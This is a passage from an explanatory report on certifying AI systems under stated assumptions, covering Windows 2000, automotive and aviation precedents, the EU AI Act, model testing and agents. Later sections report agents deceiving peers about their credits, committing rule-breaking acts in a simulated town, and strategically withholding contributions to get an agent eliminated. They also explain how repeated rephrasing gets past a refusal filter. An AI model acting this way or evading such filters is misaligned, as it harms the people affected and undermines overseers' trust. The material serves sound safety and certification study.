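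Common Criteria lets a developer make assumptions only about the product's surroundings, because a developer that could make assumptions about the product itself could assume whatever it was supposed to prove. Evaluators can also object to assumptions that are unrealistic for that type of product. They do not assess how the developer arrived at its list of threats and assumptions, although Common Criteria states that the usefulness of the result depends strongly on that list.

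### How Microsoft presented the Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002 Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at level 4 of 7. The level reflects how thoroughly the evaluators worked, not how demanding the requirements were. NIAP, the US government partnership that oversaw the evaluation, stated the assumptions in its *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2002). It expected customers to use the system in "a relatively benign environment", on controlled premises and with competent, trustworthy administrators. It also assumed every part of the network followed the same security rules under a single management.

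An office computer that exchanged email with strangers did not meet the network assumption. Yet Microsoft (2002) announced a certificate for the "broadest set of real-world scenarios yet achieved by any operating system" and did not mention the assumptions. The scenarios were mostly functions, such as virtual private networks and single sign-on, but a buyer could easily have mistaken them for circumstances of use. In the same announcement, an industry analyst recommended making certification at such levels a top criterion for all software purchases. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) says Microsoft "heavily touted" the certificate.

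Security researchers objected within days. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro quoted the standard set of requirements behind the certificate, which covers only "inadvertent or casual attempts to breach the system security". He translated this for ordinary users, starting with "Don't hook this to the Internet". He also claimed that an evaluation at this level need not examine the software at all, which understates the work done on Windows 2000. According to NIAP, the evaluators ran the developer's whole automated test suite on five configurations and added tests of their own. Shapiro conceded that no more complete set of requirements for operating systems existed at the time, and that Linux was no better.

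The announcement gave buyers little chance to read the certificate correctly, though none of this proves that they misread it. The details were in the manuals. Microsoft's *Chapter 3. Administering Windows 2000 Security* tells administrators to make sure that the assumptions hold, including the assumption that administrators are "not careless, willfully negligent, or hostile". But *Chapter 4. External Security Measures* tells them that secure operation does not depend on the environment meeting any requirements. An expert can reconcile the two chapters, because Common Criteria distinguishes assumptions from requirements. An administrator who does not know this could reasonably conclude that the checks are optional.

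### Car parts developed out of context

A supplier may write safety software before any carmaker has ordered it. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, explains how to use one.

ZVEI illustrates safety analysis with a program that locks a car's steering column. The program must never lock the steering while the car is moving, and it gets the speed from another computer in the car. If that computer wrongly reports a speed of zero, the program could lock the steering on a motorway. A supplier might develop this program without knowing which cars will use it. The supplier can make the program check each message for transmission errors, but has to assume that the other computer measures the speed reliably.

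The supplier writes this assumption into a *safety manual*, and the carmaker has to do the rest:

1. It compares the safety requirements that the supplier assumed with those of the actual car.
2. It makes sure that the car meets every assumption in the manual.
3. If something does not match, it adds a safety measure or rejects the part.
4. It deals with any safety requirements that the part does not cover.

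ZVEI warns that a carmaker deciding whether to use such a part can easily overlook this work.

Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues write the assumptions as contracts in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. Under a contract ⟨A, G⟩, the part guarantees behaviour G if assumption A holds. *Strong* contracts contain the assumptions that every setting must meet. *Weak* contracts add a guarantee for settings that also meet a further assumption. For example, the steering lock might need a reliable speed signal in every car, and guarantee a faster response only in cars with a faster network. Weak contracts would suit AI systems, because one certificate could guarantee different levels of accuracy in different settings.

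Šljivo and colleagues also consider incomplete lists of assumptions. In their example, a component's timing depends on how the software was compiled, but a related contract omits this. The danger is greater with machine learning, because developers may not know what their model relies on. The program that appeared to detect hip fractures, for example, depended on an unlisted assumption about scanners and the urgency of orders.

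### Separate approvals for aircraft equipment

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets minimum performance standards for each type of aircraft equipment and authorises manufacturers that meet them to produce it. According to the FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)*, this authorisation does not permit installation, which needs separate approval based on the requirements for the particular aircraft.

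FAA's *Technical Standard Order Program* (2017) describes what the manufacturer must provide. The limitations it states for the equipment must be detailed enough for the installer to judge whether the equipment is compatible with the aircraft and its other systems. If the manufacturer has not shown that the equipment will perform its function once installed, it lists the tests that the installer still has to carry out. It should also summarise known but unresolved software problems and their effects. Whoever approves the installation must decide whether the standard and the instructions are adequate for that aircraft. FAA's *Installation of TSOA Articles and LODA Appliances* (2011) sets out the evidence that installers must present.

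| | IT security | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the maker states its assumptions | Evaluation documents and user guidance | Safety manual | Installation instructions and limitations |
| Who has to check them | Buyer | Carmaker | Installer and whoever approves the installation |
| Where the check has to appear | Nowhere | Safety case for the vehicle system | Application for approval of the installation |

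A carmaker employs safety engineers, and an aircraft installer has to convince an authority that the certificate's assumptions hold. A buyer of Windows 2000 might have had no relevant expertise and did not have to convince anyone. Many organisations that buy AI systems are in the same position.

### Assumptions under the AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use, which come close to a list of assumptions. The instructions must describe the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could affect it, the human oversight measures, and the necessary hardware and maintenance. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data.

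The Act does not require the provider to say which of these statements the assessment result depends on. In the declaration of conformity, the provider simply declares that the system complies with the Act. If the instructions state that "results may vary with image quality", a hospital learns that image quality matters, but not how poor an image can be before the tested accuracy no longer applies. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to require more, including performance figures with the conditions under which they hold and a list of interactions the provider has not yet tested.

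The reasons for each condition belong in a *safety case*, the structured argument that English health organisations already have to write for their software. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the program finds at least 90 percent of brain bleeds". *Evidence* can be a test report, for example. The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim, so an explanation of what happens to the claim if an assumption fails also belongs in the argument.

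### A model certificate for a triage program

Imagine a program that examines CT scans of the head and moves those with suspected bleeding to the front of the radiologist's queue. The scope of its certificate could look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Statement in the certificate | Where the hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Version 3.2 with an alarm threshold of 0.40 | Program settings |
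| Purpose | To decide the order in which radiologists read scans, not to rule out bleeding | Department's written procedure |
| Result | Flags at least 90% of scans with bleeding and at most 10% of scans without | Radiologists' reports |
| Patients | Adults in emergency departments where 6 to 20% of scans show bleeding | Last year's reports |
| Images | Slices up to 5 mm thick, from the listed scanners | Data stored with each image |
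| Reading | A radiologist reads every scan within one hour, flagged or not | Times in the reporting system |
| Further guarantee | Flags at least 95% of scans with bleeding if slices are no thicker than 1 mm | Data stored with each image |
| Not tested | Children and patients who have had brain surgery | Referral forms |
| Reassessment | After a new version, a broken condition or too many missed bleeds | Monthly review |

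The further guarantee is what Šljivo and colleagues call a weak contract. The hospital already keeps the records in the last column, so it can check the conditions without knowing how the program works. In its 2024 draft on certification schemes, ISO/IEC reserved an annex for the content of AI certificates, so scheme owners may eventually have an international template for such a table.

The safety case for the program could claim that radiologists see most bleeds sooner and that no patient with a bleed waits more than an hour for a reading. The accuracy test supports the first claim. The second does not depend on accuracy, because only the condition on reading protects a patient whose bleed the program misses.

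### A hospital that breaks one condition

Suppose that a hospital buys the program and meets the conditions on patients and images. At night its only radiologist is on call at home. She used to read every scan within an hour. Now she reads the flagged scans and leaves the others for the morning shift. The hospital makes 2,000 scans a year at night, 10 percent of them show bleeding, and the program flags 92 percent of those:

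2,000 scans × 10% with bleeding = 200 patients

200 patients × 8% not flagged = 16 patients

Each year, 16 patients with a brain bleed may wait until morning for a radiologist, when they would previously have waited no more than an hour. The program still performs as certified, and if the hospital tested the program on its own scans, it would find that the accuracy was fine.

The hospital could restore the condition by paying a remote service to read the unflagged scans at night, or it could use the program only during the day. Lowering the threshold would reduce missed bleeds, but some patients would still wait until morning, and the certificate does not cover other thresholds. The hospital could also ask the provider for evidence that the program can safely rule out bleeding. However, the certificate excludes ruling out bleeding as a purpose, and a hospital that adopts it without the provider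 may take on a provider's duties.

### When the provider changes the software

A hospital can meet every condition on the day it installs the program and still find the certificate out of date a year later. Certifiers traditionally deal with this through surveillance. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products covered by EU safety law and at most four years for systems with a listed use. But most providers of systems with a listed use assess their own systems, so no notified body comes back to check.

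Software changes much faster than certificates expire. The Windows 2000 evaluation covered the system with Service Pack 3 and one further fix. When the next security patch came out, administrators had to choose between installing it, which meant no longer running the evaluated version, and keeping a known flaw. The evaluators had also assessed Microsoft's procedure for fixing flaws, but the certificate did not automatically cover the fixes.

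To avoid this, the AI Act distinguishes ordinary changes from a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after a system is sold or first used that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the system stays with its current user. For systems that continue to learn, the article exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

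The provider of the triage program can change the colour of the flags without a new assessment. It probably needs one if it retrains the program without having planned to and the program then misses more bleeds in older patients. Yearly retraining that the provider described in the original assessment may be exempt, depending on how precise the description was.

The United States has a more developed version of this for medical devices. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. According to the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. A plan for the triage program might run as follows:

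1. The manufacturer retrains the program once a year on recent scans from the listed scanners.
2. It tests the new version on 2,000 scans that it has not used for training.
3. It releases the new version only if this flags at least 90 percent of scans with bleeding, overall and for each scanner.
4. It tells hospitals what has changed and updates the instructions.
5. If the new version fails the test, hospitals keep the old one.

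Plans can also include changes that differ between sites. This offers a way to certify programs that hospitals tune to their own patients, because the FDA can approve the tuning method and the test that each tuned version must pass. A manufacturer that uses the same 2,000 test scans every year can compare versions easily, but those scans will gradually become less like those of current patients.

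A change that is minor for the provider can be serious for a particular deployer. The FAA's rules for aircraft equipment take this into account. The manufacturer classifies a change according to the standard for the equipment, while the holder of the aircraft's approval has to make sure the aircraft still complies. The manufacturer should also change the part number if a change might affect installation. Suppose a new version of the triage program is equally accurate overall but no longer works well with slices thicker than 3 mm. A hospital that uses 5 mm slices needs to know this before the update, and a new version number would at least give it a reason to ask.

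Sometimes even the provider does not know about a change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on another company's language model, which that company may update without notice. The version the assessor examined may then no longer be available.

### When only the setting changes

Article 3(23) covers changes to the AI system. If a hospital replaces its scanner, loses its night radiologist or starts scanning different patients, the system stays the same, so Article 43(4) does not require a new assessment. Change plans in the United States are similarly limited to changes that the manufacturer makes to the device.

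Unchanged software has already caused trouble when its assumptions stopped holding. In 2021, Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched off Epic's sepsis program in April 2020 because it was raising spurious alarms after the COVID-19 pandemic changed the hospital's patients.

Most changes are less dramatic. Suppose that the hospital with the triage program begins to scan every older patient who has had a fall. Few of them have a bleed, so the share of scans with bleeding drops from 12 to 4 percent, below the range in the certificate. If the program still flags 92 percent of scans with bleeding and 7 percent of scans without, the figures change as follows:

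| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with bleeding | 12% | 4% |
| Scans flagged | 17% | 10% |
| Flags that are correct | 64% | 35% |

The provider might notice the change first, if the program reports how many scans it flags, but it could not tell what had caused the change. If the share of scans with bleeding had stayed at 12 percent and a new scanner setting had reduced the program's sensitivity from 92 to 35 percent, the share of flagged scans would also have fallen to about 10 percent, and most patients with a bleed would be waiting at the back of the queue. To distinguish the two causes, somebody has to compare the flags with the radiologists' diagnoses, which are in the hospital's records.

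Article 72 requires the provider to run a *post-market monitoring* system that collects and analyses data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that the provider can evaluate whether the AI system still complies with the Act. The data may come from deployers, who must also monitor the AI system and inform the provider where relevant. Article 72 does not say which data a hospital must supply, so the provider has to specify this in its monitoring plan and contracts.

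| | Can see | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Share of scans flagged at each hospital, complaints | New staff rotas, final diagnoses |
| Hospital | Diagnoses, reading times, new equipment and patients | Whether other hospitals have the same problem |
| Notified body, if there is one | Provider's monitoring records | Conditions at individual hospitals |
| Authority | Reports of serious incidents | Problems that nobody has reported |

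The hospital is best placed to notice that a condition no longer holds, but the staff who know about a change may not realise that it affects the certificate. The manager who changes the night rota has probably never seen the certificate. The hospital could therefore add the certificate's conditions to the forms it already uses to approve new scanners, rotas and referral rules.

Some changes will show up only in the results. Bisconti and Galisai recommend a rule, written in advance, for when a significant change triggers a new evaluation. They also want the provider to update its safety case when operating conditions shift, even if the model stays the same. Since a full evaluation every time could be too expensive, they propose that standards separate what automatic monitoring can track from what needs a periodic test or a formal reassessment.

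The hospital makes 500 scans a month, of which 60 show bleeding. It could request a reassessment after any month in which the triage program fails to flag ten or more of the 60. If the sensitivity is still 92 percent, this will happen by chance in about 2 percent of months, or roughly once every four years. If the sensitivity has dropped to 80 percent, this rule has a 79 percent chance of detecting the drop in the first month. A hospital with six bleeds a month would need ten months to collect the same number of cases, so it should rely more on reporting changes in its equipment and routines.

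The rule works only if radiologists read the unflagged scans as carefully as the flagged ones, because nobody counts a bleed that both the program and the radiologist miss. A hospital that leaves unflagged scans until morning discovers the program's mistakes late, possibly because a patient has got worse. The condition on reading therefore protects patients and makes it possible to monitor the program.

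### Whether deployers can check the assumptions

Conditional certificates can shift responsibility to people who cannot fulfil it. Shapiro observed that most customers lack the expertise to work out their own security needs, and that vendors are unlikely to let them examine the code. The Windows 2000 certificate supports his point, because it assumed that every system on the network belonged to a single management domain, which an administrator who needed email could not ensure. In England, most deployments of health software lacked the full safety assurance that the rules require.

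A provider could use an assumption to excuse almost any error. Suppose a certificate assumed that "a clinician reviews every result and corrects mistakes". Common Criteria would allow this as a statement about the program's surroundings, but the assumption would make the program's accuracy nearly irrelevant. Trials of automation bias have found that doctors often follow wrong advice, even after training. An assessor should therefore reject the assumption or require the provider to show in a test with users that clinicians catch the mistakes.

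It is better to give each check to whoever can do it than to leave the assumptions out of the certificate, which would not help deployers because the result would still depend on them. The triage program can read the slice thickness from the image file and reject scans outside the certified range. The provider can supply a spreadsheet for comparing flags with diagnoses, much as equipment manufacturers list the remaining tests for aircraft installers. The hospital has to check reading times and staffing itself, but this takes no knowledge of AI. If neither side can check a condition, such as "patients resemble the training data in all relevant respects", the provider should test the program more widely or claim less.

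Someone also has to check that the hospital does its part. A separate approval for every installation, as in aviation, would be expensive and delay useful programs, so it makes sense only where a broken condition could kill someone. For other systems, an accreditor that already visits the hospital could ask to see the completed checks. The objection is strongest where the deployer cannot check and answers to nobody. In those cases the provider should not be able to rely on the assumption in its defence, because it knew when it sold the system that nobody would check.

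## Assessing general-purpose models and agents that have no single use

The maker of a program that sorts head scans can state who should use it, on which patients and under what conditions. The developer of a large language model cannot be this specific, because customers use the same model to summarise meetings, write software, screen job applicants and ask about symptoms. Some also find uses the developer did not anticipate. Without an intended purpose, an assessor does not know which errors to measure, whose data to use or how many errors to accept.

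An assessor of a general-purpose model could wait until somebody builds a product with it and then assess the product, or she could test the model itself for properties that matter in every use. EU law combines the two approaches.

### Duties on the model and duties on the system

The Act defines a *general-purpose AI model* as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its rules for these models have applied since August 2025. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

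*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains how the duties divide. Suppose a company licenses a model from a large AI developer, builds a recruitment assistant on it, and sells the assistant to employers.

| Party | Legal role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Provider of the model | Document the model, comply with copyright law, summarise the training data |
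| Recruitment company | Provider of a high-risk system | Meet the high-risk requirements and carry out a conformity assessment |
| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the assistant |

The developer has further duties if its model poses a *systemic risk*. The Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others. The developer must evaluate the model, try to provoke harmful behaviour, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. These duties are not a conformity assessment, and the developer does not have to name a purpose for the model.

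The recruitment company must obtain the developer's documentation and take the model's known limitations into account. Nannini and colleagues stress that the company's duty to manage risks goes further than what the developer discloses. If the model ranks applicants with foreign names lower and the documentation does not mention it, the company still has to find out.

### Why no standard for models exists yet

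By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for a harmonised standard on general-purpose models. It refers developers to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, and presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. But the European Parliament's research service points out that only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity.

One plausible reason for preferring a code is speed, since the standards for high-risk systems are already long overdue. Methods for testing what the most capable models can do are also still changing, so a committee that standardised them now might have to start again before finishing. A code is more flexible, but it gives the developer less legal certainty. A standard for models would not help the recruitment company much, because the company would still have to show that its own assistant treats applicants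 properly.

### Excluding high-risk uses in the terms

Suppose a company sells a general office assistant with access to customers' email, files and databases, and some customers might use it for recruitment. According to Nannini and colleagues, the company can either exclude employment, credit, health care and similar uses, both by contract and by technical means, or design the assistant for the strictest requirements that a foreseeable use would bring.

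They do not consider it enough for a company to state in general terms that its product is not meant for high-risk uses if customers can easily set up such a use. The company might therefore stop the assistant from connecting to recruitment software, but a manager can still paste twenty CVs into the chat window and ask for the best five. To prevent that, the company would have to make the assistant refuse to read CVs, which would also stop it from helping a job seeker improve her own.

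If the manager goes ahead, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system, as in the earlier example of Microsoft's Copilot. The manager has probably never heard of this rule, so in practice nobody assesses the assistant for recruitment. Nannini and colleagues also think it is unsettled whether the Act's entry on employment covers a general platform that its provider never designed for screening applicants. An exclusion in the terms may protect the company from liability, but it does little to protect the applicants.

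Designing for the strictest requirements is hard because they differ from one use to another. Evidence that the assistant ranks job applicants fairly does not show that it judges borrowers fairly. The company would have to choose some uses, assess the assistant for each and exclude the rest, and the problem of the CVs would then recur for every excluded use.

### Hazards that attach to the model

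Some dangers do not seem to depend on a model's intended use or where it is deployed. Suppose a language model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. That person is not using the model for its intended purpose, so the purpose is irrelevant, and the victims have nothing to do with the deployment. Such help would be unacceptable in any hospital, school or shop, so it does not need a locally set threshold, as false alarms do. The test also has to come before release, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. On this view, an assessor who waits for a deployment will be too late, and a hundred deployers who each test for the same danger will waste their money.

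This objection is largely right. The requirement applies to the model wherever people use it, and the Code of Practice already treats several hazards this way. Developers of models with systemic risk have to consider loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They can start on all of these without knowing any of their customers.

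But the danger also depends on who can reach the model and what stands in their way. Suppose a company's filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and that each attempt has the same chance of getting through. Someone who tries 100 different phrasings will get at least one answer with a probability of

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

If the company closes an account after three blocked requests, the probability falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 percent per account, even though the model and the filter are unchanged. If the developer instead publishes the model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour), users can run the model without the filter or an account, and can retrain it to stop refusing.

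A model connected to specialised biology software may be able to help with steps it could not manage with text alone. Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, thinks autonomy and tool use could decide whether a model is designated as a systemic risk.

A test of the model alone is therefore most useful when the result is reassuring. If skilled testers with good tools and no filter cannot get dangerous help from the model, its customers probably cannot either. That result holds for every deployment until somebody retrains the model or better tools appear. If the testers do get dangerous help, the developer has to show that its safeguards work for the people who will have access. The evidence it needs will differ between a public chatbot and a service for vetted biologists.

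Even a test of the model itself has to assume some context of use. Testers have to decide whether the attacker they are imitating is a beginner or a trained microbiologist, and compare the model's help with what that person could find with a search engine. Because the attacker can be the same for every customer, a standard could describe them once, but it could not do the same for a typical employer or hospital.

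### Testing applications in Singapore

Most of the things that can go wrong with a language model are a concern in fewer settings than help with weapons. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* points out that a model with excellent benchmark scores can still fail once a company has combined it with its own data, filters and other components. Singapore has tried to find out what testing the finished application involves.

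The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included an airport chatbot, a program that summarised medical reports and a tool that drafted emails to a bank's wealthy clients. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the model inside it. The organisations first decided which risks mattered to them. Most worried about inaccurate output, but a Malaysian customer-service company also wanted to know whether its chatbot might offend local religious and racial sensitivities.

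Only five of the 17 cases used standard benchmarks, mostly to test for general problems such as toxic content or insecure code. Ten cases simulated unusual situations, nine used test data specific to the application, and seven used *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. In 13 cases the participants had trouble finding or generating suitable test data.

Choosing a measure was also difficult. A common score for summaries gives every fact in the source equal weight, but in a colonoscopy report the number of polyps may be the one fact that matters. If a summary gets 19 of 20 facts right but gives the wrong number of polyps, it scores 95 percent and the patient may get the wrong follow-up. The testers at Changi General Hospital therefore checked intermediate steps as well as the final text. They compared the facts the model had extracted with a doctor's list, and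 separately worked out which follow-up the medical guideline required for those facts. They could then tell whether a wrong recommendation came from misreading the report or from misapplying the guideline.

Tests of a single application are less suitable for finding rare failures. If prompts fail independently, catching a failure that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, with 99.99 percent confidence, takes about 92,000 prompts. In a contribution to the report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates that it takes about 10,000, but that many would have only a 63 percent chance of revealing the failure. Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases, and with 300 the chance is about 3 percent. A developer that tests a model on behalf of all its customers can run far more prompts than one hospital can, which is another good reason to test for rare and serious hazards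 centrally.

The pilot is good evidence of how much work it takes to test an application. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds. The pilot does not show whether the applications were safe, because the organisers did not ask for the results. It also did not compare the tailored tests with benchmarks on the same application, so nobody can tell how many faults the benchmarks would have missed. The advice to test applications individually comes partly from firms that sell such tests.

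A permanent programme, the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), has since replaced the pilot. It also keeps results confidential, and participants should not expect a regulator's approval at the end. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest cases included a hiring agent and a chatbot that offers emotional support to children.

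The *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, announced in May 2026, recognises testing firms as competent within a defined scope but does not certify the systems they test. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that would make benchmarking and red-teaming of generative AI more reproducible and comparable.

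### Three levels of testing in the United States

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that puts the same application through three kinds of test. In *model testing*, evaluators give the application prepared prompts to check what it can do. In *red-teaming*, people try to make it break its rules. In *field testing*, people use it much as they would in ordinary life.

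One scenario in the pilot asks for a chatbot that can discuss a television series without giving away the plot. The chatbot might refuse to answer every prepared question about the ending, yet reveal it to a red-teamer who pretends to be the scriptwriter and to an ordinary user who only asks whether a character is worth getting attached to. These two failures need different fixes, and a single overall score would not show which had occurred. Similarly, in the trial of medical chatbots with the public, the models did much better on complete written cases than in conversation.

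The other two scenarios involve planning meals and giving travel information. Researchers can test such tasks on the public without endangering anyone. The television chatbot stands in for any system that has to keep information from some of its users. A bank could reuse ARIA's method more easily than its scores. It could not rely on the chatbot's result for its customers' account details, because people try harder to get at money than to find out how a series ends.

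### Agents that choose their own steps

An *AI agent* plans and carries out a series of actions, using tools such as email, databases or a web browser, with little human involvement. The lack of a single intended use is a bigger problem for agents because they take actions as well as answer questions. Nannini and colleagues note that the same design can screen CVs, which is high-risk, or summarise meeting notes, which usually brings only transparency duties. They advise providers to start by listing all the actions an agent can take, the data and systems it can reach, and the people it can affect.

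Such a list can be short even when the agent can behave in a vast number of ways. An agent with ten tools that takes six steps can use them in a million different sequences, but an assessor may not need to test them all. If the agent's connection to a mailbox only allows reading, it cannot delete a message in any of those sequences. Nannini and colleagues want providers to enforce limits outside the model, because the model may not follow an instruction such as "do not delete files". An assessor can verify such a limit once, and a certificate can state it as a condition.

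Limits on individual tools do not rule out harmful combinations. A recruitment agent may need to read applicants' files and send emails, which would also let it send one applicant's file to another. Some agents also find new tools while they run. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers, but the provider cannot arrange one in advance for a service that the agent has yet to find. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the conformity assessment therefore describes a set of tools that the agent may no longer use.

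Agents can also change without an update. For example, a recruitment agent might keep notes between sessions. After an employer rejects several applicants from one college, the agent might record that its graduates are usually unsuitable and rank later ones lower. The provider has changed nothing, so it is unclear whether this counts as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. Gradual changes through memory are the hardest to classify. Nannini and colleagues think that choosing among documented tools does not count if the original assessment covered it, but that unplanned learning from users' data may well count.

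They recommend that providers save the agent's memory, tool list and permissions at fixed intervals and compare its behaviour with what they originally assessed. For the recruitment agent, the provider could run the same 500 applications every month and investigate whenever any group's ranking shifts by more than a set amount. They argue that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements without such records. They call this the current legal position, but they wrote before the July postponement, which gives providers of recruitment agents until December 2027 to start keeping records.

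Assessors are looking for common methods. *AI Agents*, from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes a four-month trial with Google that tested computer-operating agents in three government uses with different levels of risk. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* covers an exercise in which several national institutes tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats.

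### When only the rules change

An agent's behaviour can also depend on the rules under which it works with other agents. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) had three agents play a simple game in which each holds some resources and decides how much to contribute to a shared target. If the group falls short, a rule determines who is eliminated. In a real deployment, elimination might mean shutting an agent down or cutting its budget.

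Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents could reach it alone. But if the rule eliminates the poorest agent after a failed round, they can contribute nothing until that agent is eliminated, then contribute later.

Chen tried five rules in 228 combinations of resources and targets, with seven language models, for a total of 33,924 games. In each game all three agents ran on the same model. For every model, changing only the rule moved the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points. The table gives this share for three of the models and three of the rules.

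| Model | Nobody until the end, then everyone if the group is short | Poorest agent each failed round | Richest agent each failed round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 71% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 46% | 58% |

Eliminating the richest agent was the safest of the five rules for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for Claude Haiku 4.5. An assessor who approved the rule after testing it only with Gemini 3 Pro would have been badly wrong about Claude Haiku 4.5.

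Telling the agents the rule also affected the results. In a further experiment with GPT-5.1, Chen deleted the sentence saying that the poorest would be eliminated, but kept the rule in force. The share of single-round games in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81 to 22 percent. In three-round games, the share fell only from 87 to 65 percent, because the agents could work out the rule from the first elimination.

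### When the other agents change

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran agents together for much longer. Groups of ten spent 15 days in a simulated town with a town hall, a police station and more than 120 tools. Four versions of the town each used a single model, and a fifth mixed all four models. All five had the same rules, which banned theft, violence and arson.

All ten agents survived and committed none of these crimes when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but none survived longer than four days on Grok 4.1 Fast. The next table shows the share of actions that broke the rules.

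| Model | Among its own kind | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety depends partly on the surrounding population, and that a model certified in isolation may behave unsafely among other companies' models. Their figures only weakly support this warning. The large change was an improvement in the Grok agents, while the deterioration in the Claude agents rests on three acts out of 8,168. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations. The Grok town also collapsed so early that the Grok agents' violation rates in the two towns may come from different phases of a run.

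The Claude town had no crimes, so it would have looked faultless in a certification based on crimes alone. But it had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases, typically of an agent claiming to have run out of credits when the records showed otherwise. The researchers confirmed no deception by the two Claude agents in the mixed town, where three or four cases would have been expected at the same rate per agent.

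### How far simulations support claims about certification

Chen's experiment gives the better evidence of cause and effect, because only the rule changed between games. One counterexample is enough to show that good behaviour under one rule does not guarantee good behaviour under another. But the agents could not talk to each other, and few companies run anything like this game. Chen accepts that the numbers will not apply to other settings and proposes repeating the procedure with each deployment's own agents and rules, and again whenever either changes.

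The simulated town looks more like a real deployment, but it is harder to say why anything happened there. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and report one representative run of each. They used the companies' cheaper models and describe their observations as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models. Their results are a reason to test agents alongside other agents, but a certifier cannot use them to estimate how often a particular agent will misbehave.

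Akkil and colleagues would like certifiers to test models in representative mixtures, but someone would have to decide which mixtures are representative. Ten agents drawn from four models can form 286 mixtures, and the study covered five. A company also does not choose the suppliers' agents that its purchasing agent deals with, and may not learn when a supplier replaces one.

Limits on what an agent can do are easier to certify than how it behaves around other agents. Akkil and colleagues cite a proof that a suitable prompt can bring out any behaviour a model had some chance of showing before safety training. They therefore want the surrounding software to block forbidden actions, as do Nannini and colleagues. A laboratory can check that a purchasing agent cannot spend more than €500 on an order, even if another agent persuades it to try. This check would not show whether €500 is the right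 limit, or how many bad orders of €499 the company could afford before somebody noticed.
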